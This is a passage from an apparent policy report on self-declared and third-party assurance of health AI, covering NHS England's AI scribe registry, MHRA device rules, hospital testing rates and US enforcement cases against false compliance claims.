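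*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models.

### Who pays the assessor

Critics of independent assessment note that the vendor usually pays for it. A certification body that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. TrustX is open only to members of the Responsible AI Institute, and the Institute's *Practical support for responsible AI governance* invites partners to license its controls and offer clients assurance that the Institute confirms. A consultant could then sell a vendor both advice and a route to the badge. The Coalition for Health AI's nearly 3,000 member organisations include technology companies that its guidance will affect, but also hospitals and patient groups. The allegations against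 Delve concerned audits that were supposed to be independent.

Supporters can reply that companies also pay their financial auditors, and that investors still find those audits useful. But financial auditors need licences, must follow rules on conflicts of interest and can be sued by investors. AI assessors have far fewer of these safeguards. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* calls the field a "fragmented, early-stage practice". The British government has set out to fix this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025, and in June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

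Having assessors paid by the vendors they assess is a much more serious problem for process certificates than for tests with a stated limit. An assessor can generously call a vendor's governance "effective" without lying, but would have to lie to report that a tool detected at least 80% of sepsis cases in every group if it hadn't. Vendors can still deceive an honest assessor, as a health-records company did when it passed certification testing by concealing its software's faults.

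### Certificates that buyers misread

URAC's marketing is less clear than its disclaimer. URAC's *Health Care AI* invites developers to "Position your AI product as the gold standard for safety, equity, and compliance". A vendor that took this advice would be advertising what URAC says it doesn't certify, and a hospital that saw the seal on a sepsis tool would reasonably assume that somebody had tested it.

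Assessors could reduce the problem by dictating the sentence a certified company may use and withdrawing the certificate from companies that change it. Supporters also argue, correctly, that process is worth certifying in its own right, because a good process leads somebody to notice when a tool gets worse, whereas a test result shows only how it did on one date. A hospital still needs the test result as well as the certificate.

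### Costs for small vendors

Small vendors can least afford outside assessment. Commenters raised this concern with NTIA most strongly about compulsory licences. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, warned of a "regulatory moat" around established companies. NTIA agreed that the benefits of requiring proof had to be weighed against keeping the market open.

Voluntary schemes avoid creating a barrier to entry that protects incumbents, but they may not attract many companies. Fierce Healthcare reported that organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and that regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it. The eight accreditations granted by September are consistent with this, though the scheme is young.

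Cheaper methods might help. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite savings of 40–70% in compliance costs from automated tools in other fields, though nobody has shown the same for AI. Schnabl and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method moves audit costs from regulators to developers, but that wouldn't help a start-up. Shared tests seem more promising. If ten hospitals paid for one test of AI sepsis tools, open to any vendor, a vendor with eight staff would take the same test as a large one without paying to build it.

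### Models that change after the audit

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told NTIA that assessments before release are not enough, because they may miss how a system behaves once people use it. A vendor may also update its model a month after an audit, and annual visits like those for ISO/IEC 42001 would catch the change late.

Attestable audits handle updates well, because a changed model has a different hash and the old result no longer applies to it. The auditor can then run the same test on the new version, which takes far less work than designing the test. OSCAL files could also support repeated checks. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues include a field for how often a control should run after release, although their system only covers the period before release.

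A hash can't detect a change in the patients, though. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, its sepsis alarm will be used on people whose blood counts are very different from those in the test, and the model may do worse even though it hasn't changed. Only the hospital can notice this, by continuing to compare the alarms with what happened to the patients. This may be the best argument for the Joint Commission's decision to certify hospitals, since monitoring is one of the things it examines.

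## Whether buyers check the claims

Relying on self-declaration makes sense only if enough buyers test vendors' claims to make a false one risky. England is a good place to see whether they do. Since January 2026, its National Health Service (NHS) has kept a list of companies that have declared that their AI scribes meet NHS standards. An AI scribe, which officials call ambient voice technology (AVT), listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and often a letter to the patient as well.

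The standards are the NHS's own and are more concrete than NIST's or WHO's. Suppliers also have to attach evidence, which few vendors do when they claim to follow the NIST AI RMF. This self-declaration should therefore be among the easiest for buyers to check.

### How a supplier joins the NHS registry

NHS England, the national body that leads the health service, set out the terms in its notice *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025). One aim was to bring order to a market that a national official had called a "Wild West", according to the trade magazine HSJ (2026). The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* counted 118 scribes in November 2025, just before the registry opened, by searching the web, procurement portals and the medical-device register. Only nine claimed to be registered as medical devices, and the researchers could find only six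 of those on the register. The count is slightly uncertain, because the preprint's figures for how clinicians could get the products add up to 121.

The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). By 8 October it had 30, including Microsoft, Heidi Health and Accurx. Under the notice as it stood in February, a supplier had to submit:

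1. a price list
2. a form describing how the scribe connects to electronic patient records
3. a video of up to three minutes for each capability, such as summarising a conversation
4. a document on performance and monitoring, covering the model's accuracy, limits and bias
5. product literature for buyers
6. evidence of benefit in the NHS, for example a case study
7. a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form, the NHS's standard assessment for digital products, with its certificates
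8. proof of registration as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, in which manufacturers certify themselves
9. evidence that the company monitors the product's safety after launch
10. a declaration about the product's capability and performance, signed by an authorised officer

This package is much better than a claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", because a named officer signs it and a buyer who reads item 4 will find out how the company measures accuracy. But the notice sets no minimum accuracy, so a company whose scribe gets one drug name in fifty wrong could complete all ten items honestly. The supplier also chooses which case study to send.

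### What NHS England checks

The National Commercial and Procurement Hub reviews each application within two weeks. It tells the supplier about errors or missing documents, comments on the videos by letter and telephone, and lets unsuccessful applicants try again. NHS England describes this as "preliminary completion checks against the requirements and standards". It adds in *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* that it will make no other checks and does not endorse any listed supplier.

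The team does a bit more than count files, because somebody watches the videos. But each supplier records its own video, presumably of a consultation that went well. The video can show a buyer that the scribe can produce a referral letter, but not how often the letter is wrong.

The public can see only the suppliers' names. NHS organisations can get the evidence from the Hub on request, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. Patients, independent researchers and rival suppliers cannot, although rivals would have the strongest motive to find an exaggerated accuracy figure. The registry is less open in this respect than the OECD's Hiroshima reports, which anyone can read.

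NHS England also leaves it to suppliers to keep their documents current. The notice has a procedure for joining but none for removing a supplier whose product gets worse or whose declaration turns out to be false. The registry page says it will be updated whenever new suppliers join, and gives no other reason for an update.

NHS England has been less careful in its publicity. Its launch announcement urged NHS organisations to use the registry and said the technology could "accurately generate real-time transcriptions and clinical summaries". It cited a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites, in which clinicians spent 23.5% more of their time interacting directly with patients and appointments were 8.2% shorter. Those results measure time, not accuracy, and come from a test of a single scribe, whereas the registry opened with 19 suppliers.

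A supplier can just as easily use the registry to gain credibility. Tandem Health, which is on the list, presents the registry in *Welcoming the AVT Self-Certification Registry* as a sign of "innovation built on transparency, governance, and evidence". A practice manager who had read only that and the launch announcement might well assume that someone had tested the products.

Tom Micklewright, a GP and digital lead in Cheshire and Merseyside, had hoped for a catalogue in which somebody had approved every product and would approve each new version. In Computer Weekly's *NHS digital ambition needs reality check amid frontline work pressures*, Micklewright complained that suppliers assess themselves "and nobody checks you", even when a product is updated, so local organisations still have to do their own assurance. Micklewright was glad that the digital team, after debating whether to wait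 for the national scheme, had built its own framework.

The criticism is right about what the registry lacks, but NHS England never claimed it was an approval scheme. The registry also saves buyers work, because a hospital comparing five scribes would otherwise have to ask each company for the same ten items, and some would probably send marketing material instead.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

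Item 8 was the only one on the list that involved a regulator, and its status changed within six months. York (2026) writes in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* that NHS England's guidance had treated almost anything beyond simple transcription as a medical device since April 2025. HSJ adds that NHS England warned hospitals in 2025 against scribes without at least Class I registration. York recalls that suppliers rushed to register and that some NHS leaders doubted the quality of the suppliers' hastily assembled safety controls. York's firm sells help with registration, so it has little reason to belittle the process.

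The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took a narrower view in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. A scribe is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The MHRA judges that intention by the claims in the instructions, labelling and promotional material, and gives nine examples, five of which are in the table.

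| What the scribe does | How the maker presents it | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | As an administrative aid | No |
| Exactly the same | As something that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | As an aid to coding | No |
| Summarises, and offers "insights" that include possible diagnoses | As an administrative aid, with a warning about the insights | Yes |
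| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's approval | As an autonomous agent | Yes |

The first two rows are most relevant to anyone who relies on vendors' claims, because the software is identical and only the advertising differs. A vendor that exaggerates in its brochure becomes subject to regulation, while one that describes the same product modestly does not. Few statements about AI affect the company making them so directly. The MHRA also rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker implies the opposite elsewhere.

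On the same day, NHS England edited its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* notice. It removed Class I registration and evidence of monitoring after launch from the list of things suppliers must demonstrate, but kept the opening paragraph's statement that they "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". Professional advisers have interpreted this differently. York tells hospitals not to expect proof of registration from every supplier, whereas the law firm Bird & Bird advises that listed suppliers "will generally need to be registered as a medical device". A hospital that assumed in October that all 30 suppliers held a registration could have cited the notice's opening paragraph, but might still have been wrong.

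Buyers did not lose an independent test through the change, because nobody outside the company approves a Class I product. But registered manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors, fears that when an unregistered scribe leaves out something important, responsibility will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. It also expects regulators to treat similar products differently because of how companies market them, and the first two rows of the table support this. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the clarity.

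The remaining rules depend on somebody noticing when an AI scribe starts to do more than its maker admits. Australia's regulator spent a year reviewing scribes and is now moving to take compliance action against companies whose products work as medical devices without approval, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). In England, much of the responsibility for noticing falls to the hospital.

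### What the local buyer has to do

NHS England writes on the registry's page that "All assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, sets out what that involves. Before using a scribe, a hospital or GP practice should appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and a hazard log, and assess the risks to patients' data. It should confirm that the supplier has met DCB0129, the clinical safety standard that eClinicalWorks cites in its summary and that applies whether or not a product is a medical device. It should also ask for evidence of error and omission rates, and check that the product works with different accents.

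Once the scribe is in use, the buyer should audit the notes. NHS England wants the buyer to collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and suggests comparing the supplier's reported figures with those the buyer observes. That comparison would expose a false accuracy claim. The guidance also lists questions to ask about a product, such as whether the transcript labels who is speaking and whether clinicians can review the clinical codes that the software generates.

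NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, told hospital boards that their contracts should give them rights to audit compliance and deal with poor performance, including whenever the supplier updates its AI model. A hospital with that clause no longer depends on the supplier to mention an update, the problem Micklewright complained about.

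Buyers have a financial reason to check suppliers' claims. NHS England warns that an NHS organisation may be liable for harm caused by an AI scribe, because it cannot transfer its duty of care to the supplier. The organisation can try to recover the money from the supplier, and the guidance recommends a contract that sets out each side's responsibilities. There is little case law, so neither side can be confident of the outcome.

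A large teaching hospital could follow the guidance in full, but a GP practice with four doctors almost certainly couldn't without help from its integrated care board, the body that plans health services for a region. NHS England was still preparing templates for the hazard log and safety case when it wrote the guidance. The boards are also short of staff because the government has told them to cut their running costs by up to half. Micklewright reports that they have been asked to do less digital work without being told who will take it over.

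The arrangement also wastes effort. If each of England's 42 boards reviewed 3,000 notes to find out how often a particular scribe invents a medication, they would read 126,000 notes between them to answer the same question. Some local testing is worth repeating, because accents and record systems differ between Liverpool and Cornwall, but most of it isn't. NHS England lists "reduces duplication" among the registry's purposes. The notice provides for buyers to share the suppliers' documents, but it has no step for hospitals to send back what they find.

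### Errors that users miss

The last check on an AI scribe is the clinician who reads its draft before saving it. The MHRA relies on this check to distinguish administrative tools from medical devices, since every scribe in its non-device examples produces a draft for a clinician to review.

Many clinicians who use AI scribes seem to read the drafts closely enough to find errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used scribes. Among those users, 32% reported errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications, though 55% still rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. The sample of users is small and 86% of them used one product, Heidi Health, so the figures are weak evidence about other suppliers.

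Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began collecting patients' experiences after people complained to its local branches. According to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), several patients had found other mistakes, which a health professional had missed. One of them, who worked in health care, spotted a wrong diagnosis in an appointment summary.

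Stanciuc (2026) describes more of the watchdog's cases in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one, and a third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac when the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned it. Mistakes like these are hard to spot because the sentence around them reads normally.

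These stories can't show how common such errors are. Healthwatch received 44 accounts through a survey that people chose to answer, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do in their own notes. The cases also aren't linked to named suppliers, so a buyer can't use them to choose between products.

Checking a scribe's draft also uses up some of the time the scribe saves. NHS England expects scribes to save up to two or three minutes per consultation. If carefully comparing the draft with what the patient said takes one minute, a third to a half of that saving is lost. A GP who is running late therefore has a reason to skim the draft.

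Patients are a poor substitute for buyers in checking these claims, because many don't know there is anything to check. Healthwatch commissioned a representative poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, and nearly 90% of those who had an appointment in the past year were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably involved no scribe, but the poll doesn't show how many did without the patient being told. In the same poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable if the professional promised to check the scribe's work.

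### How many American hospitals test their models

English buyers have detailed instructions for testing, but the best evidence on how many buyers test anything is American. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology. It found that 65% used predictive models, such as sepsis alarms. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

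About two in five of the surveyed hospitals had not checked whether their models worked on their own patients, and more than half had not looked for bias. The true situation may be worse, because the hospitals were reporting on themselves. A hospital that ran its sepsis alarm on fifty old records and one that followed 10,000 patients for a year could both say they had checked.

Testing was more common among hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. An independent hospital with little money is therefore the most likely to rely on the vendor's claims and the least able to pay for an outside assessor. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 79% got them from the company that supplies their electronic records. That probably makes testing feel less necessary, since the hospital already trusts the software that contains the model.

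Federal rules gave these hospitals some help. From January 2025, ONC required developers of certified records software to show users the kind of information found in a model card for each predictive tool they supplied. The 31 items included the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, the data used to develop it, how the developer had checked for unfairness, and measures of performance. This information went to the software's users, whereas the summaries that EHRYourWay and MIE published were open to anyone. Developers could mark some items, including the results of outside validation, as unavailable, but a hospital would then at least see that they were missing.

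In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the model-card requirement as part of a wider cut to its rules for certified software, meant to reduce the burden on developers. The survey gives the proposal some support. If many hospitals don't test their models, they probably don't read 31 items about each one, and developers may be paying to produce documents that nobody reads.

But removing the requirement would do the most harm to hospitals that don't run their own tests, because they have only the developer's evidence. A hospital could still write the same 31 items into its contract, as the NHS advises its own buyers to do with audit rights, but a small rural hospital has far less power than ONC to insist on them.

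## Whether regulators catch false claims

Regulators may challenge a vendor's claims even if its customers never test them. No US law requires companies in general to follow the NIST AI RMF, but several laws penalise companies that mislead people about what they follow. A company can therefore legally ignore the guidance, but it breaks the law if it falsely claims to follow it. The FTC says of one voluntary privacy scheme that a company claiming to take part "must live up to its requirements".

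No regulator appears to have acted over a false claim to follow the NIST AI RMF, WHO's AI guidance or the OECD's AI principles. The closest cases concern other self-declarations, about privacy schemes, encryption, security standards and the error rate of an AI tool for hospitals.

### What a regulator has to prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Ramirez (2017), who then chaired the FTC, set out the test in a letter to the Swiss government. For a claim about a sepsis tool, the FTC would have to show that:

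- the vendor stated something, did something or left something out
- this was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably
- it was material, meaning likely to affect the customer's decision

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the vendor meant to deceive. Hospitals probably count as consumers, since the FTC's health privacy guidance treats dentists who bought office software as consumers. Materiality should be easy to show if the hospital asked about the NIST AI RMF in its supplier questionnaire.

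The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it negotiates a consent order, often lasting twenty years, in which the company agrees not to repeat the claim. Some companies also pay money under the order. Breaking an order can be expensive, and in 2012 Google paid a $22.5 million penalty for allegedly doing so. The FTC has no power over most non-profits, according to Ramirez, unless they operate for the profit of their members.

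The False Claims Act applies to anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented" a false claim for payment by the federal government (quoted in Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP Over Cybersecurity Program*). The government must show that the claim was false, that the falsehood mattered to its decision to pay, and that the company knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

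Private individuals can bring False Claims Act cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, which gives employees a strong reason to report what they know. But the Act protects only federal money. A vendor that lied about its sepsis tool to win a contract with a veterans' hospital could face a case, while the same lie to a private hospital often wouldn't lead to one.

### Claims to belong to a privacy scheme

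European law restricts sending personal data abroad. Under Safe Harbor, American companies could receive the data if they declared to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles. Privacy Shield replaced it in July 2016. It also relied on self-certification, which companies had to renew every year (Dechert, *Federal Trade Commission Reaffirms Commitment to Enforce EU-US Privacy Shield*, 2017). The EU's highest court has struck down both schemes.

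By January 2017 the FTC had brought 39 cases over Safe Harbor. In 36 of them, it alleged that the company had falsely claimed to be certified. Many of these companies had let their certification lapse but still described themselves as members. The FTC could establish this from the company's website and the Commerce Department's records, without investigating how the company treated data.

Only three cases, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, were about whether a company had broken the principles themselves. For example, the FTC alleged that Google had used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network without giving users the notice and choice that the principles called for. Twenty-year orders required all three companies to set up privacy programmes and undergo independent assessments.

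More than three members of Safe Harbor probably broke its principles. The FTC's figures suggest that it mostly caught what was easy to catch, although Ramirez points out that the FTC also looked for breaches of the principles whenever it investigated a member's privacy or security practices.

The Privacy Shield cases followed the same pattern. The first three, in September 2017, were against a maker of personnel software, a printing firm and a manager of leases for wireless companies. All three had started certification but not completed it. In a later group of five, four had also failed to finish their applications. The fifth, EmpiriStat, which provides services for clinical trials, kept claiming to be certified after its certification lapsed in 2018.

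The FTC also alleged that EmpiriStat had falsely claimed to comply with the principles, because the company had not checked that its published privacy policy was accurate and fully implemented. This part of the case is the closest to an alignment claim because it concerns a step in a company's internal process. The FTC could call the omission a breach because Privacy Shield required members to do this check every year, whereas NIST requires no such check of AI RMF users.

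### A seal that nobody had issued

According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the online therapy service BetterHelp displayed a seal on its website attesting that it complied with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. The seal appeared near several others that third parties had provided. Customer service staff told people that the company was "HIPAA certified". But no government agency or other third party had reviewed BetterHelp's practices for compliance with HIPAA.

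In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in consumer refunds. Only one of the FTC's eight counts concerned the seal, and most of the others concerned BetterHelp using people's health information for advertising after promising to keep it private. The case therefore doesn't show what a false seal alone would cost. The settlement also requires an outside privacy assessment every two years for twenty years, and bans BetterHelp from misrepresenting whether it complies with, or is certified by, any government-sponsored privacy, security or other compliance programme.

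Vendors' trust centres often show a NIST badge beside certificates from outside auditors. The FTC's guidance warns against "loose language suggesting some government imprimatur that doesn't exist". A badge reading "NIST AI RMF certified" would clearly fall under that warning, because NIST does not certify anyone. A badge reading "NIST AI RMF aligned" might too, if buyers took it to mean that NIST had looked at the product.

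Companies that hand out seals can also be liable. The FTC alleged that Tested Green sold environmental seals with no evidence behind them, and it proved in court that ECM gave its customers certificates with false claims about biodegradability. A business that sold NIST AI RMF badges without checking compliance would run the same risk.

### Encryption in dental software

Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold Dentrix G5, a program dentists use to store patients' records. For two years its newsletters and brochures promoted the software's "encryption capabilities" and its help with meeting "data protection regulations". The FTC (2016) alleged that the company knew Dentrix masked data with a simpler method than the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST recommends. Henry Schein paid $250,000 and had to tell every affected customer that the product did not provide industry-standard encryption.

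An outside researcher found the weakness and explained it to a privacy blogger, who complained to the FTC and later described the episode in *Henry Schein settles FTC charges it misled customers about encryption* (2016). According to the FTC's complaint, Henry Schein's database engine supplier had warned it about the form of data protection the engine used, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dental Practice Software Provider Settles with FTC Over Deceptive Encryption Claims* (2016) reports. Henry Schein described the matter as a disagreement over the word "encrypted". Under the final order it neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Mondaq's *Henry Schein Practice Solutions Inc. to Pay $250,000 Under Final FTC Order*.

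In its case against Henry Schein, the FTC used NIST's recommendation to define "industry-standard encryption", an otherwise vague phrase. It did not accuse the company of falsely claiming to follow NIST. Voluntary guidance can therefore help a regulator even when a vendor never mentions it, provided the guidance is specific. NIST recommends a named encryption method, so a regulator can check whether a program uses it.

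Henry Schein One now sells Dentrix, and the company's trust centre states that "mechanisms exist" for managing AI risks. The FTC would find that statement much harder to disprove than the old encryption claim, because almost any policy could count as a mechanism.

### A score of 104 that should have been −142

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to implement every control in NIST Special Publication 800-171. The publication lists security measures for organisations that handle sensitive government information. Contractors report their compliance as a score from −203 to 110, where 110 means every control is in place.

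In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Alston & Bird reports that the company had implemented only 22% of the controls. MORSECORP left the old score in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. By then its head of security, Kevin Berich, had filed a False Claims Act complaint, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

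MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million in March 2025 and admitted these facts about its scores. Berich received $851,000, or about 18%. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first False Claims Act settlement over a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

Some evidence suggests that the company's security improved. Outside assessors scored it at 57 in June 2023, 82 that October and 110 in May 2024. This is encouraging for hospitals that want their vendors to improve as well as be honest, although the consultant's findings might have led to some of the changes without the lawsuit.

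The case also shows that self-assessment can be unreliable even against a precise standard. MORSECORP scored itself 246 points too high, although it had a published list of controls and a method for scoring them. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the case as the ninth settlement under an initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third about this NIST publication. Nine settlements in more than three years is few for a government with thousands of contractors, so other inflated scores have probably gone unnoticed.

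### Illumina's security standards

In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing systems, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses between February 2016 and September 2023. The government contended that Illumina had no adequate product security programme and had falsely claimed that its software adhered to security standards, including those of ISO and NIST, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

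Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, brought the case and received $1.9 million. Of the $9.8 million settlement, $4.3 million was restitution, according to Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc*. The Justice Department states that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

The Illumina case comes closest to treating guidance as binding. Orrick's *Medical Devices, Cybersecurity & The False Claims Act* (2025) explains that the FDA's quality regulation for medical devices contained no specific rules on cybersecurity, so Lenore's complaint depended on the agency's non-binding guidance. The government also argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into its systems. If a court accepted both arguments, an AI vendor could be liable for falsely claiming to follow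 non-binding guidance, even if no patient had been harmed.

No court has accepted Lenore's allegations against Illumina, because the company settled, and the settlement does not mention the FDA's guidance. Lenore could also point to passwords written into the software and two product recalls. A former employee of an AI vendor might have nothing as concrete to report about a claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF".

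### The error rate of a hospital AI tool

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells a generative AI product that drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is output that the model has invented.

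In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement. Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years and did not require Pieces to pay anything. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its hallucination rate is accurate.

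The claim that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contained a severe error was unusually easy to state as a test, but checking it would take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that it was true, somebody would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take one person more than five years of full-time work. Pieces had produced over 5.4 million summaries, more than enough for such a review. A hospital could ask how many of them a person had reviewed, which would help it judge how well supported the advertised rate was.

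Hospitals did not learn the true error rate from the settlement, but they now have a way to find out, because the company must define its figures or get them audited. This may be more useful to a buyer than a fine, which would have revealed nothing about the product.

### A claim to use a NIST framework

The closest case to a claim about the NIST AI RMF involved an older NIST framework, and the regulator dropped the case. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in one of its updates and may have gained access to thousands of its customers. In a security statement on its website, the company had described its password rules and access controls and said that it used the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Like the AI RMF, that framework is voluntary and consists of functions, categories and subcategories.

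The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023 for overstating the company's security. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts to be "corporate puffery", meaning boasts too general to mislead an investor. He let only the claims over specific website statements about passwords and access controls proceed.

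The SEC then accepted in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds had used the framework during the period in question and had implemented other practices the company described. SolarWinds called this "a remarkable change of tune", according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025). The SEC ended the case on 20 November 2025 and wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it was exercising its discretion.

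The SEC had two years, access to internal documents and a famous security failure to investigate, but it still conceded that the company had used the NIST framework. The company's claim may have been true, since a company can use a framework and still suffer a breach. Similarly, a sepsis tool that missed many cases would not disprove its maker's claim to be aligned with the AI RMF.

The case does not support a general rule, because the SEC was enforcing securities law, which differs from the FTC's deception test. Tannenbaum and colleagues also think another court could easily have reached a different result. Under the current administration, the SEC has shifted its focus to more blatant fraud.

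### Whether an alignment claim would escape

In most of these cases, the regulator could check the company's claim against something definite, such as a list of members or a recommended algorithm. The table lists the closest equivalent claims an AI vendor could make and shows whether a regulator could disprove them.

| Case | What the regulator could point to | Nearest claim by an AI vendor | Could a regulator disprove it? |
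|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield | No current certification | "We have adopted the NIST AI RMF" | Rarely, because NIST keeps no register of adopters |
| BetterHelp | No outside review | "NIST AI RMF certified" | Yes, because NIST has no certificate |
| Henry Schein | NIST's recommended encryption method | "Industry-standard AI risk management" | Rarely, because no single method is standard |
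| MORSECORP | A list of controls and a scoring method | "We meet 70 of the 72 subcategories" | Partly, where documents are missing |
| Pieces | A stated error rate | "Our tool detects 90% of sepsis cases" | Yes, with enough patient records |

The weakest wording is therefore safest for the vendor. If the FTC objected to "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", the vendor's lawyer could reply that NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories. MORSECORP could not make that argument, because its contracts required all the controls.

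A more detailed claim exposes a vendor to more legal risk. Akka states that its review board signs off every AI system, which would be false if a single system had skipped that step. This added risk is one reason to take Akka's attestation more seriously than that of a vendor that only displays a badge.

Whistleblowers started both of the False Claims Act cases described here, but outsiders noticed the problem with Dentrix, and anyone could have found a lapsed privacy certification. In both of those cases, the evidence was public or inside a product that outsiders could examine. Evidence about a vendor's claim to align with voluntary guidance is mostly in the vendor's own files, so a false claim would probably surface only if an employee came forward.

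### Why vague claims may still be risky

NIST's flexible wording may not protect a vendor, because the FTC judges a claim by what customers understand it to mean. If most hospital buyers took "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" to mean that somebody had tested the product, a vendor that had tested nothing would have misled them, even if NIST's text allows the claim. The FTC could survey buyers to establish how they understood it. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so it could ask the vendor for records that existed on the day the claim appeared.

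An employee's evidence could also prove a claim false. For example, an email in which a manager admitted that nobody at the company had read the framework, but asked for the badge to be posted anyway, would show that the claim was false under any reading of the framework. The employee would have a financial reason to come forward if the vendor had sold its product to a federal agency that cared about the framework.

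This argument works well against vendors that did nothing. It is much weaker against a vendor that did a little, such as writing a one-page memo on bias, because no agency has said how much work "aligned" implies and buyers may disagree. An agency with limited staff would also have easier cases to bring, as the FTC's record on Safe Harbor suggests.

The lack of any case so far is weak evidence that alignment claims are safe, or that most are true. MORSECORP settled more than four years after it reported its score, and Illumina settled nearly two years after Lenore sued. NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023, but RXNT's claim dates from June 2025 and Akka's from April 2026. At a similar pace, a case about such claims might not become public until 2028 or later. Whistleblower suits begin under seal, and Ramirez notes that the FTC conducts many more investigations than it makes public.

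Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so hospitals can't sue under it. But they can complain to the FTC, as the blogger did about Dentrix. A complaint that quoted a precise claim and attached the hospital's own test results would let the FTC compare the two, which it couldn't do with a screenshot of a badge.

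## What self-attestation in health technology has shown

Health technology companies declared their own compliance long before anyone asked them about AI frameworks. They mostly declared it to governments, often against requirements far more specific than NIST's, so self-declaration should have worked unusually well. Investigators and courts have also looked inside some of the companies, which nobody seems to have done to check a claim of being "aligned with the NIST AI RMF".

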